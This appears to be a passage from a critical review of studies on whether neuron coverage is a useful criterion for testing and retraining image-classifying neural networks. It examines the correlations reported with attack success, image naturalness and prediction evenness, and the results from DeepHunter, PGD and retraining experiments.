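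Not all of these objections carry over to neural networks. Java tests range from a few instructions to millions, so their number is a poor measure of testing effort. Images are more uniform because each one passes through the same network and needs one label, so the number of images is a reasonable measure of effort. The limit on the correlation does not apply directly either, since Junjie Chen and colleagues used rank correlations and measured a share of errors rather than a yes-or-no outcome. Nor could such a limit turn a positive relation into a negative one. Holding size constant weakened a positive correlation in the Java programs, sometimes to nothing, whereas many of the correlations for image classifiers with mixed suites were below zero.

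The objection to random selection is more serious. The Tianjin University group that wrote the 2020 study and its revision built its suites by random sampling and then measured their coverage. It did not test whether images chosen to raise coverage reveal more errors than a random suite of the same size. The group's correlations show that coverage is a poor way to judge an existing suite, but it could still be useful for deciding which test to add next.

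## Does generating tests to raise coverage produce better tests?

The studies of randomly drawn suites left open whether images made to raise coverage are better tests than images made without that aim. Harel-Canada and colleagues studied a version of this question in 2020. They built 2,095 test suites by altering images to increase neuron coverage, then measured how many errors each suite caused, how natural its images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions covered the possible classes. They report in their abstract that higher coverage made suites worse in all three respects. Their tables mostly support this for naturalness, but they show no consistent relation between coverage and errors, and they weakly suggest that predictions were more evenly spread when coverage was higher.

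### A term that evens out activations

Pei and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had both found that ordinary adversarial attacks barely change neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore added a term to the CW and PGD attacks that pushes the activations in a layer toward uniformity. In the CW version, the attack looks for the change δ to a picture x that minimizes

α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ over layers l of div(out(l, x + δ), U)

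while every pixel stays within its valid range. The first two parts are the ordinary CW attack, with h as the network, y as the correct label, L as a loss that is low when the network gets the label wrong, and α as the constant that balances the two. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is here the largest change to any single pixel. In the new part, out(l, x + δ) is the list of activations in layer l, and U is the uniform distribution, in which every neuron is equally active. The weight λ determines how much the new part counts.

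The function div is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a layer of m neurons, let p(i) be neuron i's share of the layer's total activation. Then

KL(p, U) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / (1/m)) = log m + Σ p(i) · log p(i)

This is zero when all the neurons are equally active and reaches its maximum, log m, when only one neuron is active.

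Suppose a layer has four neurons with shares of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The divergence is 0.78, using natural logarithms. If the attack changes the picture so that the shares become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.11. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the activations are 1, 0.43, 0 and 0 before the attack and 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 after it. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rises from 2/4 to 3/4, but at a threshold of 0.75 it stays at 1/4.

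The term is a stand-in for coverage. In a 2019 master's thesis, an earlier version of the 1,623-suite study, Harel-Canada explains that calculating coverage took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack goes through thousands of steps. The stand-in is much faster, but it pushes each picture to activate many neurons evenly, whereas coverage also rises when different pictures activate different neurons. A suite could reach full coverage with pictures that each activate their own small group of neurons, and the term would penalize all of those pictures. The study therefore tests one way of raising coverage, and arguably not the one a tester looking for variety would choose.

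### The suites

Four of the eight networks classify MNIST digits. Two of these, FCNet5 and FCNet10, have 5 and 10 layers, and each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The other two, Conv1DNet and Conv2DNet, use small filters. ResNet56 and DenseNet121 classify CIFAR-10 photographs and each have more than 500,000 neurons. DAVE2 and DAVE2-N steer cars from road images.

Harel-Canada and colleagues made each suite by attacking 100 images, with equal numbers from every class, using one combination of settings. They set λ to 0 or a power of 10 from 1 to 100,000, and usually applied the new term to one layer at a time. For PGD, they allowed pixels to change by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CW, they varied a confidence setting that controls how decisive the wrong answers should be. Because all the suites were the same size, the number of images cannot explain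 differences in coverage between them.

They measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. The new term raised coverage on average, and at a threshold of 0.2 the average rise ranged from 4% of the original value on ResNet56 to 55% on FCNet10. At a threshold of 0, ResNet56 and DenseNet121 already had coverage above 95%, so there was almost no room for improvement, and DenseNet121 never gained more than 0.06%. At 0.75, average coverage on DAVE2 fell by 16%.

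For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and each outcome across the suites. These are Pearson correlations, according to the thesis, and measure how closely the points follow a straight line. The group called a correlation weak below 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7 and strong above 0.7, regardless of sign. They hypothesized that coverage correlates strongly and positively with each desirable quality. A result can fall far short of this demanding standard without suggesting that coverage does harm.

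| Outcome | Strong, in coverage's favor | In coverage's favor at any strength | Against coverage at any strength | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 23 | 33 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 20 | 44 | 0 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 39 | 21 | 4 |

The 64 results in each row are not independent, because the four thresholds use the same suites. For example, both strong results for attack success come from FCNet10 under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Values are probably missing where every suite had the same outcome, which makes the correlation undefined.

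### Errors found

The group measured defect detection by the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, they divided the range of angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and treated each as a class. A tiny change in steering can therefore count as an error if it crosses a boundary, while a change of nearly 2 degrees might not if it stays within one interval.

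The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.2, the one that the group used for most of its graphs.

| Network | Original coverage | Average rise, relative to original | Correlation with success, CW | Correlation with success, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | 61.2% | 22.6% | -0.23 | -0.52 |
| FCNet10 | 16.8% | 54.7% | 0.76 | -0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | 12.7% | 8.8% | not available | -0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | 23.9% | 9.1% | -0.20 | -0.04 |
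| ResNet56 | 26.9% | 4.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | 12.9% | 7.0% | -0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | 13.3% | 4.4% | -0.17 | -0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | 14.7% | 26.8% | not available | -0.10 |

Across all thresholds, 52% of the correlations were negative and 36% were positive, and Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that increasing coverage is likely to harm defect detection. But 23 of the 33 negative correlations were weak, which leaves ten that were at least moderate, compared with nine positive ones. Without the threshold of 0, which they considered unsuitable for comparisons because coverage is already so high there, the count is seven of each.

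Many of the weak correlations could be due to chance. The 2,095 suites work out to about 130 per combination of network and attack, and with that many points a correlation usually has to be at least 0.17 from zero to be statistically significant. About 20 of the 56 available correlations are closer to zero than that. The group say they discounted results that were not significant, but their percentages include every entry in the table.

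The averages across networks are also close to zero, except for CW at a threshold of 0. At the four thresholds, they are -0.38, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.06 for CW, and 0.10, -0.08, -0.05 and -0.07 for PGD. The -0.38 depends partly on a correlation of -0.83 for DenseNet121, the network whose coverage hardly changed. A correlation can be strong even when the changes are too small to matter in practice.

These results show no consistent relation, and ResNet56 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that coverage does harm. Its correlations were moderately positive at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 under both attacks, and at 0.75 under CW. FCNet5 had moderate negative correlations under PGD at every threshold above 0. A tester with a new network would not know which pattern to expect. The thesis similarly notes that no threshold had a consistently positive or negative correlation for all networks.

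### The weight that drives both quantities

Even a clear negative correlation would have been difficult to interpret, because raising λ affects both coverage and attack success. The group report the average success rate at each value:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

With λ at 0, the attack optimizes only for fooling the network with a small change. At higher values it must also even out the activations, and a change that does this well may not fool the network. Any additional goal would probably lower the success rate. For instance, an attack that also had to make every picture slightly greener would probably succeed less often, but that would not show that green pictures are bad at revealing errors.

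If λ raises coverage and lowers success, the two will be negatively correlated across suites even if coverage itself has no influence on errors. The group did not remove this confounder by calculating the correlations separately at each value of λ. They also did not compare their term with an unrelated one of similar weight, such as a term that pulls activations toward a random pattern.

This confounder should favor negative correlations, so it cannot explain the positive ones, but other settings may. Each correlation pools test suites that differ in target layer and in pixel limit or confidence setting. A looser pixel limit lets PGD fool the network more often, and if it also raises coverage, the correlation will tend to be positive. The correlations therefore depend on which settings the group varied and by how much, as well as on any relation between coverage and errors.

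Because the success rate fell from 65% to 35%, someone who wants as many adversarial examples as possible from these attacks should leave out the coverage term. The term does not always reduce success, since about 23% of the suites had a success rate of 100%. The coverage term in *DeepXplore* also reduced the number of errors found, but Pei and colleagues defended it on the grounds that the remaining errors were more varied. Counting the errors cannot test that defence, because a count does not measure variety.

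### Naturalness

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the realism of the altered images automatically, using two scores from research on image generators. Both scores rely on Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

The Inception Score (IS) uses the class probabilities that Inception-v3 gives for each image. If p(y|x) is the distribution over classes for image x, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over the whole suite, then

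IS = exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x), p(y)))

The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 classifies each image confidently and the images belong to many different classes. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) notes that the score assumes a good generator makes images that Inception-v3 can classify with certainty. The lowest possible score is 1.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It summarizes each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in a late layer of Inception-v3, as if the activations followed a normal distribution, and then calculates

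FID = ‖μ₁ - μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ - 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets have a distance of 0. A lower FID means more natural images, so a negative correlation with FID would count in coverage's favor.

The group left MNIST out of this part because its digits have blank backgrounds, unlike the photographs the realism scores were designed for. According to the thesis, these scores tend to improve when attacks add visible noise to those backgrounds. Without MNIST, four networks remained, each with two attacks, four thresholds and two scores.

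The only strong result in coverage's favor was a correlation of 0.73 with IS, for DenseNet121 under CW. Four correlations with IS were strongly negative, the lowest being -0.94 for DAVE2-N under PGD. Of the 32 correlations with FID, 24 were positive, meaning that the images became less natural as coverage rose. Six of these were strong, the highest being 0.97 for DAVE2 under PGD. No correlation with FID was strongly negative.

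The paper states that increasing coverage "invariably increases FID". Eight of the 32 correlations in its table are negative, although seven are weak and the eighth is only -0.31. The thesis's wording, "almost invariably", was closer to the evidence.

Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate the effect with two suites generated from the same photographs. One had coverage of 0.29, an IS of 1.97 and an FID of 0.10. The other had coverage of 0.33, an IS of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96, and its images were visibly noisier. They selected this pair, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

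The evidence that raising coverage does harm is strongest for naturalness, but the confounder is present here too. In the CW attack, the coverage term competes with the term that keeps the change to the image small. When λ is high, the attack can make larger changes to get more even activations, and larger changes make images look worse. PGD instead has a fixed limit on the change, and the group attributes PGD's many insignificant results to the narrow range of distortion that this limit allows.

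The scores have weaknesses. IS partly measures the variety of classes in a suite, which overlaps with the group's third outcome, as the thesis acknowledges. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) also reports problems with IS on images that do not include a variety of the kinds of things found in ImageNet. This seems to apply to road scenes, which all show much the same thing and supplied half of the results on naturalness.

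Small samples also bias both scores, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. The size of the bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images every time does not make comparisons fair. *Demystifying MMD GANs* found that an FID that should have been approaching zero was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, and the suites here had only 100. The bias may matter less in this study than in research on generators, because the group measured how far altered images had moved from their originals, and unaltered images would score zero. But that makes FID a measure of distortion more than of naturalness, since an image of a road in heavy fog could be natural and still be far from the original.

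### Evenness of predictions

The third quality, which Harel-Canada and colleagues call output impartiality, is how evenly a network's predictions on a test suite are spread across the classes. They reasoned that a good suite should produce many different outputs. If a network labels every image in a suite "dog", the suite has probably tested only a small part of the network's behavior.

They measured this with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a community is divided among species. If p(k) is the share of images that the network assigns to class k, and |C| is the number of classes, the evenness is

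J = -Σ p(k) · log p(k) / log |C|

It is 1 when every class receives the same number of predictions and 0 when one class receives them all. For a digit classifier that labels half the images 3 and the other half 8, it is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30.

The correlations do not support the abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to "more biased prediction preferences". Of the 60 available, 39 were positive, three of them strongly, and 21 were negative. The averages across networks were positive for both attacks at all four thresholds, ranging from 0.01 to 0.35. The thesis calls this the most favorable finding for neuron coverage in the evaluation, but notes that more than half of the positive correlations were weak and not statistically significant.

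These positive results are not good evidence for coverage either, because evenness depends on whether the attack works. Every suite started with equal numbers of images from each class, and the classifiers classified nearly all of them correctly. If an attack fails completely, the predictions stay correct and evenness stays close to 1, whereas a successful attack may concentrate the wrong predictions in a few classes. A setting that weakens the attack can therefore improve the evenness score without making the errors more varied.

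The two sets of correlations fit this explanation. For FCNet10 under CW at a threshold of 0.5, coverage had a correlation of 0.75 with attack success and -0.76 with evenness. For DenseNet121 under CW at a threshold of 0, the figures were -0.83 and 0.79, and for Conv1DNet under PGD at the same threshold they were 0.58 and -0.57. The signs are opposite in at least 33 of the 52 cases where both correlations are available. ResNet56 is an exception, since its coverage correlated positively with both outcomes at most settings. Measuring evenness only among the wrong predictions would have better tested whether coverage leads to more varied errors.

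*NPC* (2022), which proposes a coverage criterion based on paths through a network's most important neurons, used the same generator on four other image classifiers. With suites of 100 images, the average correlation between neuron coverage and evenness was between -0.10 and 0.07, depending on the threshold. With suites of 500, the paper reports every correlation as exactly zero, which suggests that neuron coverage did not vary between suites. These findings agree with the mixed results of Harel-Canada and colleagues and do not support the claim that coverage biases predictions in general.

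### The digit 8

Harel-Canada and colleagues also investigated why raising coverage might bias predictions. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so an attack could raise coverage by making images resemble those classes.

They took 100 images of each MNIST digit and calculated neuron coverage for each digit at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. They then ranked the digits at every threshold, with rank 1 for the highest coverage, and averaged each digit's ranks.

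| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 4.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 7.4 |

From this they predicted that images altered to raise coverage would tend to be labeled 8 and would rarely be labeled 6. To check, they ran their attack on 30 images of each digit, all of which Conv2DNet had classified correctly. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34. The network labeled 45% of the altered images 8, and the digits 6, 1 and 9 were among the least common predictions.

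That is about 135 of the 300 images. At most 30 of these were really 8s, so at least 105 of the predictions were wrong. The suite had gained many errors and its coverage had risen considerably, but a large share of the errors were of the same kind. This criticism of coverage is more specific than the one from the correlations, because it identifies a shortcut that an attack can use to raise the score.

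The paper gives the evenness of this suite as 0.26, which is impossible. When one class has 45% of the predictions, evenness can't be lower than 0.30, its value if all the rest belong to one other class. The thesis gives 0.7394 for what appears to be the same suite, and 0.26 is 1 minus that number, so the correct value is almost certainly 0.74. The predictions were skewed, but much less than an evenness of 0.26 would mean.

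The experiment also has no control, as the group do not report how many images the same attack would have turned into 8s without the coverage term. Many digits may be easier to turn into an 8 than into a 6 for reasons unrelated to coverage. The thesis reports that predictions became less even as λ increased, which supports the group's explanation, but it gives the distribution for only one setting on one network. *NPC* reports a more extreme case on a ten-class version of ImageNet, where all the adversarial examples from this generator were assigned to the same class. If that happened even with the coverage term switched off, the attack itself caused at least some of the skew.

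The digit 8 result and the finding of Ming Yan and colleagues that neuron coverage rises with the number of classes in a suite can both be true, because the suites gained coverage in different ways. Ming Yan and colleagues added images from more classes, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues altered individual images so that each would activate more neurons, and favoring one class was an easy way to do that. High coverage may be a reasonable sign of variety in a suite, but a much poorer one if someone has optimized the suite for coverage.

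### Images from *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest*

To check whether these results applied only to their own generator, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public versions of *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest* on digits and driving scenes and repeated the analysis. For *DeepXplore*, no correlation was strong enough to support any of the three hypotheses. For *DeepTest*, the only correlation strong enough was between coverage and evenness, at a threshold of 0.5. The paper does not give the individual correlations, so we cannot tell whether the rest were negative or just weak.

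They also found that both programs had turned many driving scenes into completely white images but kept the original steering angles as labels. Nobody could steer correctly from a white image, so the resulting "errors" are not evidence of faults in the network.

The group argue that their own images were orders of magnitude more natural, but they report that the average FID of their suites was 458 times higher than that of *DeepXplore*'s and 3,887 times higher than that of *DeepTest*'s. A higher FID means less natural images, so they presumably meant "lower", which the white images make plausible.

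Both programs target coverage more directly than the KL term does, yet together they produced only one strong positive correlation. This helps answer the objection that the study's results depend on adding that particular term. Without the full results, though, the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that coverage is an unreliable guide.

### The authors' caveats and later citations

Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and say that it does not establish causation. They "do not claim that NC is useless", and accept that another method might produce natural test suites with high coverage. They warn against using coverage as the sole objective when generating tests, because a naive attempt to raise it may sacrifice other qualities. They recommend searching for errors, naturalness and evenness together. They also question whether single neurons are meaningful units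 and whether activating all of them is a sensible goal.

These caveats are hard to reconcile with causal claims elsewhere in the paper. The abstract says that increasing coverage "actually makes it harder to generate an effective test suite", and the conclusion refers to a harmful effect.

Later papers have sometimes repeated the stronger version. *D-Score* (2023), which presents a method for diagnosing weaknesses in image classifiers, states without qualification that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the finding more narrowly, saying that the added term makes PGD worse at generating adversarial examples. This is the better summary of the result on errors, because it attributes the drop in detected errors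 to the added term and not to coverage itself. It also leaves open whether coverage would help a tester choose among existing images, since every suite in the main experiment came from an attack that altered its images.

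## Does testing for coverage lead to more robust networks?

The nearest equivalent to fixing a bug in a neural network is to add the failing inputs to the training data, with correct labels, and retrain. If coverage worked for networks as it does for programs, retraining on inputs that raise it should make a network more robust, meaning better able to keep its correct outputs when someone slightly alters the inputs. Several groups tested this from 2019 onward and found that retraining often helps, but their results offer little evidence that coverage is responsible for the improvement.

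### A hundred networks, one test set per dataset

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 image classifiers. They first trained 25, 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, using designs from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families. They attacked each one with FGSM, CW and JSMA. For each attack, they retrained the network on its original training data plus the successful adversarial examples, which gave another 75 networks. They then calculated 25 measures, of which eight describe coverage, two describe robustness, and the rest describe the attacks or the side effects of retraining. The study took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

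One of the robustness measures, the global Lipschitz constant, limits how far a network's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. It is a number K for which

‖f(x₁) - f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ - x₂‖

holds for any two inputs x₁ and x₂, where f is the network. A smaller K suggests a more robust network. If every neuron in a layer receives input from the whole previous layer, the layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. For a simple chain of layers, Dong and colleagues multiply the layers' constants. Three layers with constants 2, 3 and 4 give K = 24, so changing every pixel by 0.01 can move an output by at most 0.24. The real movement may be far smaller, because the worst cases of the separate layers need not occur together.

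The other measure, the CLEVER score, estimates a lower bound on the smallest change to a given image that would make the network misclassify it. A higher score suggests a more robust network. The calculation samples gradients at many points around the image, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how steeply the gap between the top logit and another logit can shrink. If the gap is 6 and the steepest slope is 20 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 6/20 = 0.3 can close the gap.

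Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The CLEVER score can be too high when a network's gradients give little information about nearby errors, which is called gradient masking. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the calculation uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples so many random points that it is likely to escape a small region where the gradients are misleading. The score could still be too high, so an increase after retraining is evidence of greater robustness but does not prove it.

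Dong and colleagues measured how much of each network the ordinary test set covered, and calculated Kendall's tau between coverage and robustness separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER scores, with tau between -0.16 and -0.29, and had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER, while SNAC had a weak positive correlation. On MNIST, no criterion other than neuron coverage correlated significantly with either robustness measure.

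The negative values mean that networks tend to be slightly less robust when the test set activates more of their neurons. This analysis holds the test set fixed and varies the network, so it cannot show which of two test suites would find more errors in one network. It is like running one test suite on 56 different programs and checking whether the programs with more covered lines have fewer bugs. The answer could depend on how the programs differ in size and layout, and it would not tell a developer whether to write another test. Similarly, differences in network design could explain the negative values, since one family of designs may happen to have both high coverage and low CLEVER scores.

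In a second analysis, Dong and colleagues calculated how much the adversarial examples had raised the coverage of the test set for each retrained network, and how much retraining had changed the network's robustness. The two changes were uncorrelated except for TKNC on CIFAR-10, where a larger rise in coverage went with a smaller gain in CLEVER.

This analysis has 42 points for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10. With so few, tau is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.21 from zero for MNIST or 0.24 for CIFAR-10, so the study could have missed a weak relation but probably not a strong one. The sets of adversarial examples also differed in size, because the attacks' success rates ranged from 25% (JSMA on the MNIST VGG networks) to 94% (FGSM on the LeNets). More examples should raise coverage and probably also help retraining, which would favor a positive correlation, but none appeared.

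For other measures, the pattern often reversed in networks from the GoogLeNet family, especially the relation between an attack's properties and the robustness gained by retraining. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the family's unusually wide layers, but with only three GoogLeNet designs per dataset, it could also be chance. Either way, a correlation calculated across several families may not hold within any one of them.

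Improvement correlated most clearly with changes in accuracy on ordinary images, not with coverage. On CIFAR-10, CLEVER scores rose more in networks that kept or improved this accuracy during retraining, with moderate correlations. Dong and colleagues suggest designing tests with the later retraining in mind, since finding adversarial examples "should not be the end of DNN testing".

### Adding images that raise coverage

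Shenao Yan and colleagues, a separate group from Ming Yan's, varied the training images for each of eight networks: three LeNets for MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and three for SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google Street View. They added altered images to the original training set 250 at a time, choosing those that raised coverage most. After ten additions they had 11 training sets, the largest with 2,500 extra images. They trained a network on each set, attacked it, and recorded 11 measures, such as the share of attacked images it misclassified, its confidence in the wrong answers, and the size of the changes needed to cause an error.

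Coverage rose from set to set, but none of the 11 measures improved steadily. Across all networks, Kendall's tau between the coverage criteria and the attack measures ranged from -0.4 to 0.4, and most values were close to zero.

Retraining has random variation, so steady improvement is not a reasonable standard, and the correlations are the fairer test. Even so, the design was unlikely to reveal an effect of coverage. On LeNet-1, the original training set already reached 100% neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and several other scores started above 98%. The 2,500 added images equal only about 4% of MNIST's training data. The study also did not compare them with 2,500 failing images that left coverage unchanged, so an improvement in robustness would not have shown that coverage caused it.

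### DeepHunter against PGD

The same group then compared PGD with DeepHunter, a program that uses coverage to guide its search for errors. Xie, Ma and colleagues (*DeepHunter*, 2018) adapted it from fuzzing, which tests programs by repeatedly altering inputs and keeping those that reach new code. DeepHunter starts with images that the network classifies correctly and alters them at random. It can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise many times, but it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image only once, because repeating these changes tends to make the image meaningless.

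DeepHunter uses coverage to choose which images to alter further, but not to identify errors. If the network misclassifies an altered image, DeepHunter records it as an error and does not alter it further. The images that the network still gets right form a new batch, which joins the pool for more alteration if it raises coverage.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven networks, giving each combination of network and criterion 24 hours. Neuron coverage led to about 19,500 distinct failing images in total, KMNC to 34,600, NBC to 49,000, SNAC to 49,400 and TKNC to 49,500. The highest count, 54,200, came from a criterion that rewards a suite for including each layer's *least* active neurons. On ResNet-20, neuron coverage led to no errors because the search found nothing new to cover after 24 batches.

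Xie and colleagues do not report an error count for a run without coverage guidance. Two nearly opposite criteria, one for the most active neurons and one for the least active, both succeeded, which suggests that it may not matter much which neurons the images activate. A criterion may help mainly by continuing to accept new images, which keeps the search from stalling as it did on ResNet-20.

Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per network with each method. The table gives the share of images that the network got wrong and the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over the images.

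| Network | Wrong, DeepHunter | Wrong, PGD | Largest change, DeepHunter | Largest change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
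| SADL-2 (SVHN) | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SADL-3 (SVHN) | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD did better on seven of the eight networks, all except VGG-16, and its changes were much smaller. Yan and colleagues conclude that its images are of higher quality, but they doubt the distance measure. Shifting a white digit by a few pixels turns some black pixels white, the largest change a pixel can have, although the digit looks the same to a person. DeepHunter's own limit on pixel changes avoids this problem by comparing images only after any shift or rotation.

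The two columns of CIFAR-10 distances also seem to use different scales. Values above 3 cannot be on a scale from 0 to 1, where no pixel can change by more than 1, but PGD's 0.031 is 8/255, a typical limit on that scale. If so, PGD's changes were not really a hundred times smaller.

Even with a better distance measure, this experiment could not show what coverage contributes, because a random search would probably do worse than a gradient attack, whatever guided the search. The result can help someone choose between the two programs, but measuring the value of coverage would require running DeepHunter with its coverage check switched off.

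Two smaller experiments addressed coverage more directly. When Yan and colleagues added PGD's adversarial examples to a test suite ten at a time, five of the six structural criteria they tracked rose quickly and then leveled off, although each addition brought more errors. TKNP kept rising almost in a straight line, but it rose nearly as much when they added the unaltered originals, so in practice it measured little more than the number of images.

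They also modified gradient attacks to limit the change in coverage while searching for an error. These attacks still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all the networks. A tester who kept only inputs that increase coverage would discard most of the inputs that caused these errors. The paper does not report how tightly the attacks restricted coverage, but the result is strong evidence that a network can fail without entering states that the criteria count as new.

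### Retraining on each method's errors

Yan and colleagues next retrained the networks, either on coverage-guided images or with PGD. They mixed the coverage-guided images into the original training data, whereas PGD training generates new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training. The source of the coverage-guided images is not entirely clear, because they name DeepXplore and the surprise-adequacy tool SADL when describing the design but refer to DeepHunter in the results.

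The pattern is clearest in the SVHN results. Each cell gives the accuracy after retraining and the change from the original network in percentage points.

| Network and retraining | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, coverage-guided | 93.97% (+4.27) | 82.95% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-2, coverage-guided | 91.55% (+3.83) | 77.65% (+5.9) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| SADL-3, coverage-guided | 94.28% (+1.71) | 84.47% (+5.1) | 1.1% (+1.1) |
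| SADL-1, PGD | 85.8% (-3.9) | 71.25% (-4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |
| SADL-2, PGD | 81.7% (-6.12) | 66.73% (-4.8) | 44.6% (+44.6) |
| SADL-3, PGD | 87.7% (-4.87) | 74.13% (-5.23) | 50.6% (+50.6) |

Each kind of retraining helped only against the kind of image it used. Coverage-guided retraining left the networks almost defenseless against PGD, and PGD training made them worse on DeepHunter's images. If high coverage meant that a test suite had exercised most of what a network can do, retraining on the resulting errors should have given some protection against PGD too.

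The other datasets fit this pattern less well. On MNIST, PGD training slightly improved accuracy on DeepHunter's images. For LeNet-1 the gain was 3.4 points, compared with 2.37 from coverage-guided retraining. On CIFAR-10, coverage-guided retraining of ResNet-20 gained only 1.4 points on DeepHunter's images and lost 16.4 on ordinary ones. The same retraining reduced VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary images to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues blame the large changes DeepHunter had made to the images.

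The DeepHunter images here also cannot be the same as those in the comparison with PGD. LeNet-1 got 92.5% of those earlier images wrong, but the figures after retraining imply that the original LeNet-1 got about 88% of the images here right. Many of these may never have fooled the network, which would leave less room for improvement.

### Whether the criteria agree with one another

Testing several criteria would amount to repeating one test if they all measured the same thing. Yan and colleagues report that most of them correlate, but in their figures only ten of 66 pairs have a Kendall's tau of 0.4 or more. The highest, 0.94, is between NBC and SNAC, which share half of their definition. KMNC correlates with these two at 0.79 and 0.77. Even neuron coverage measured at different thresholds correlates poorly, at 0.05 between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and -0.26 between 0.1 and 0.9.

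The negative correlations are odd. Yan and colleagues describe adding inputs to a network's test suite and recording each coverage score as the suite grows. Coverage cannot fall as inputs are added, so two sequences of scores from one network cannot be negatively correlated. The figures probably pool several networks and partly reflect the differences between them. Dong and colleagues, who explicitly compared networks, found positive correlations among NC, KMNC, TKNC and the two surprise measures, while NBC and SNAC correlated mainly with each other. The criteria overlap, but a poor result for one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

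### The 2022 replication

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeats these experiments with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a fourth dataset, EuroSAT (27,000 satellite images in ten classes). Yang and colleagues also added FGSM as a second gradient attack. Three of the earlier results held. Robustness did not improve steadily as the coverage of the training set rose, gradient attacks produced significantly more errors than DeepHunter (p < 0.001), and retraining with gradient attacks did not repair the errors DeepHunter found.

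Their most useful addition to the first study's work was to compare retraining on altered images that raised coverage with retraining on altered images that did not. The network had misclassified both kinds. They retrained networks on one kind or the other over several rounds, and checked each new image against the latest version of the network. Using the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups of results, they found no significant difference on any of the 11 robustness measures.

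This is better evidence against coverage than the comparison of DeepHunter and PGD, because both groups of images came from the same random alterations and both fooled the network. It isn't conclusive, since the p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, and the lower ones are compatible with a modest difference in either direction. The procedure also added every image that met its condition, so the two groups may have differed in size. Still, if images that raise coverage made better training material, we would expect to see an advantage here.

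Yang and colleagues then asked why gradient-based retraining had not corrected the errors DeepHunter found. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images was significantly lower after this retraining than before (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had suggested that the two methods change images differently, since a gradient attack adjusts pixel values, which is a differentiable operation, while DeepHunter can also rotate or blur an image. To test this, Yang and colleagues used two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one that could change only contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise, and another that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate and blur images.

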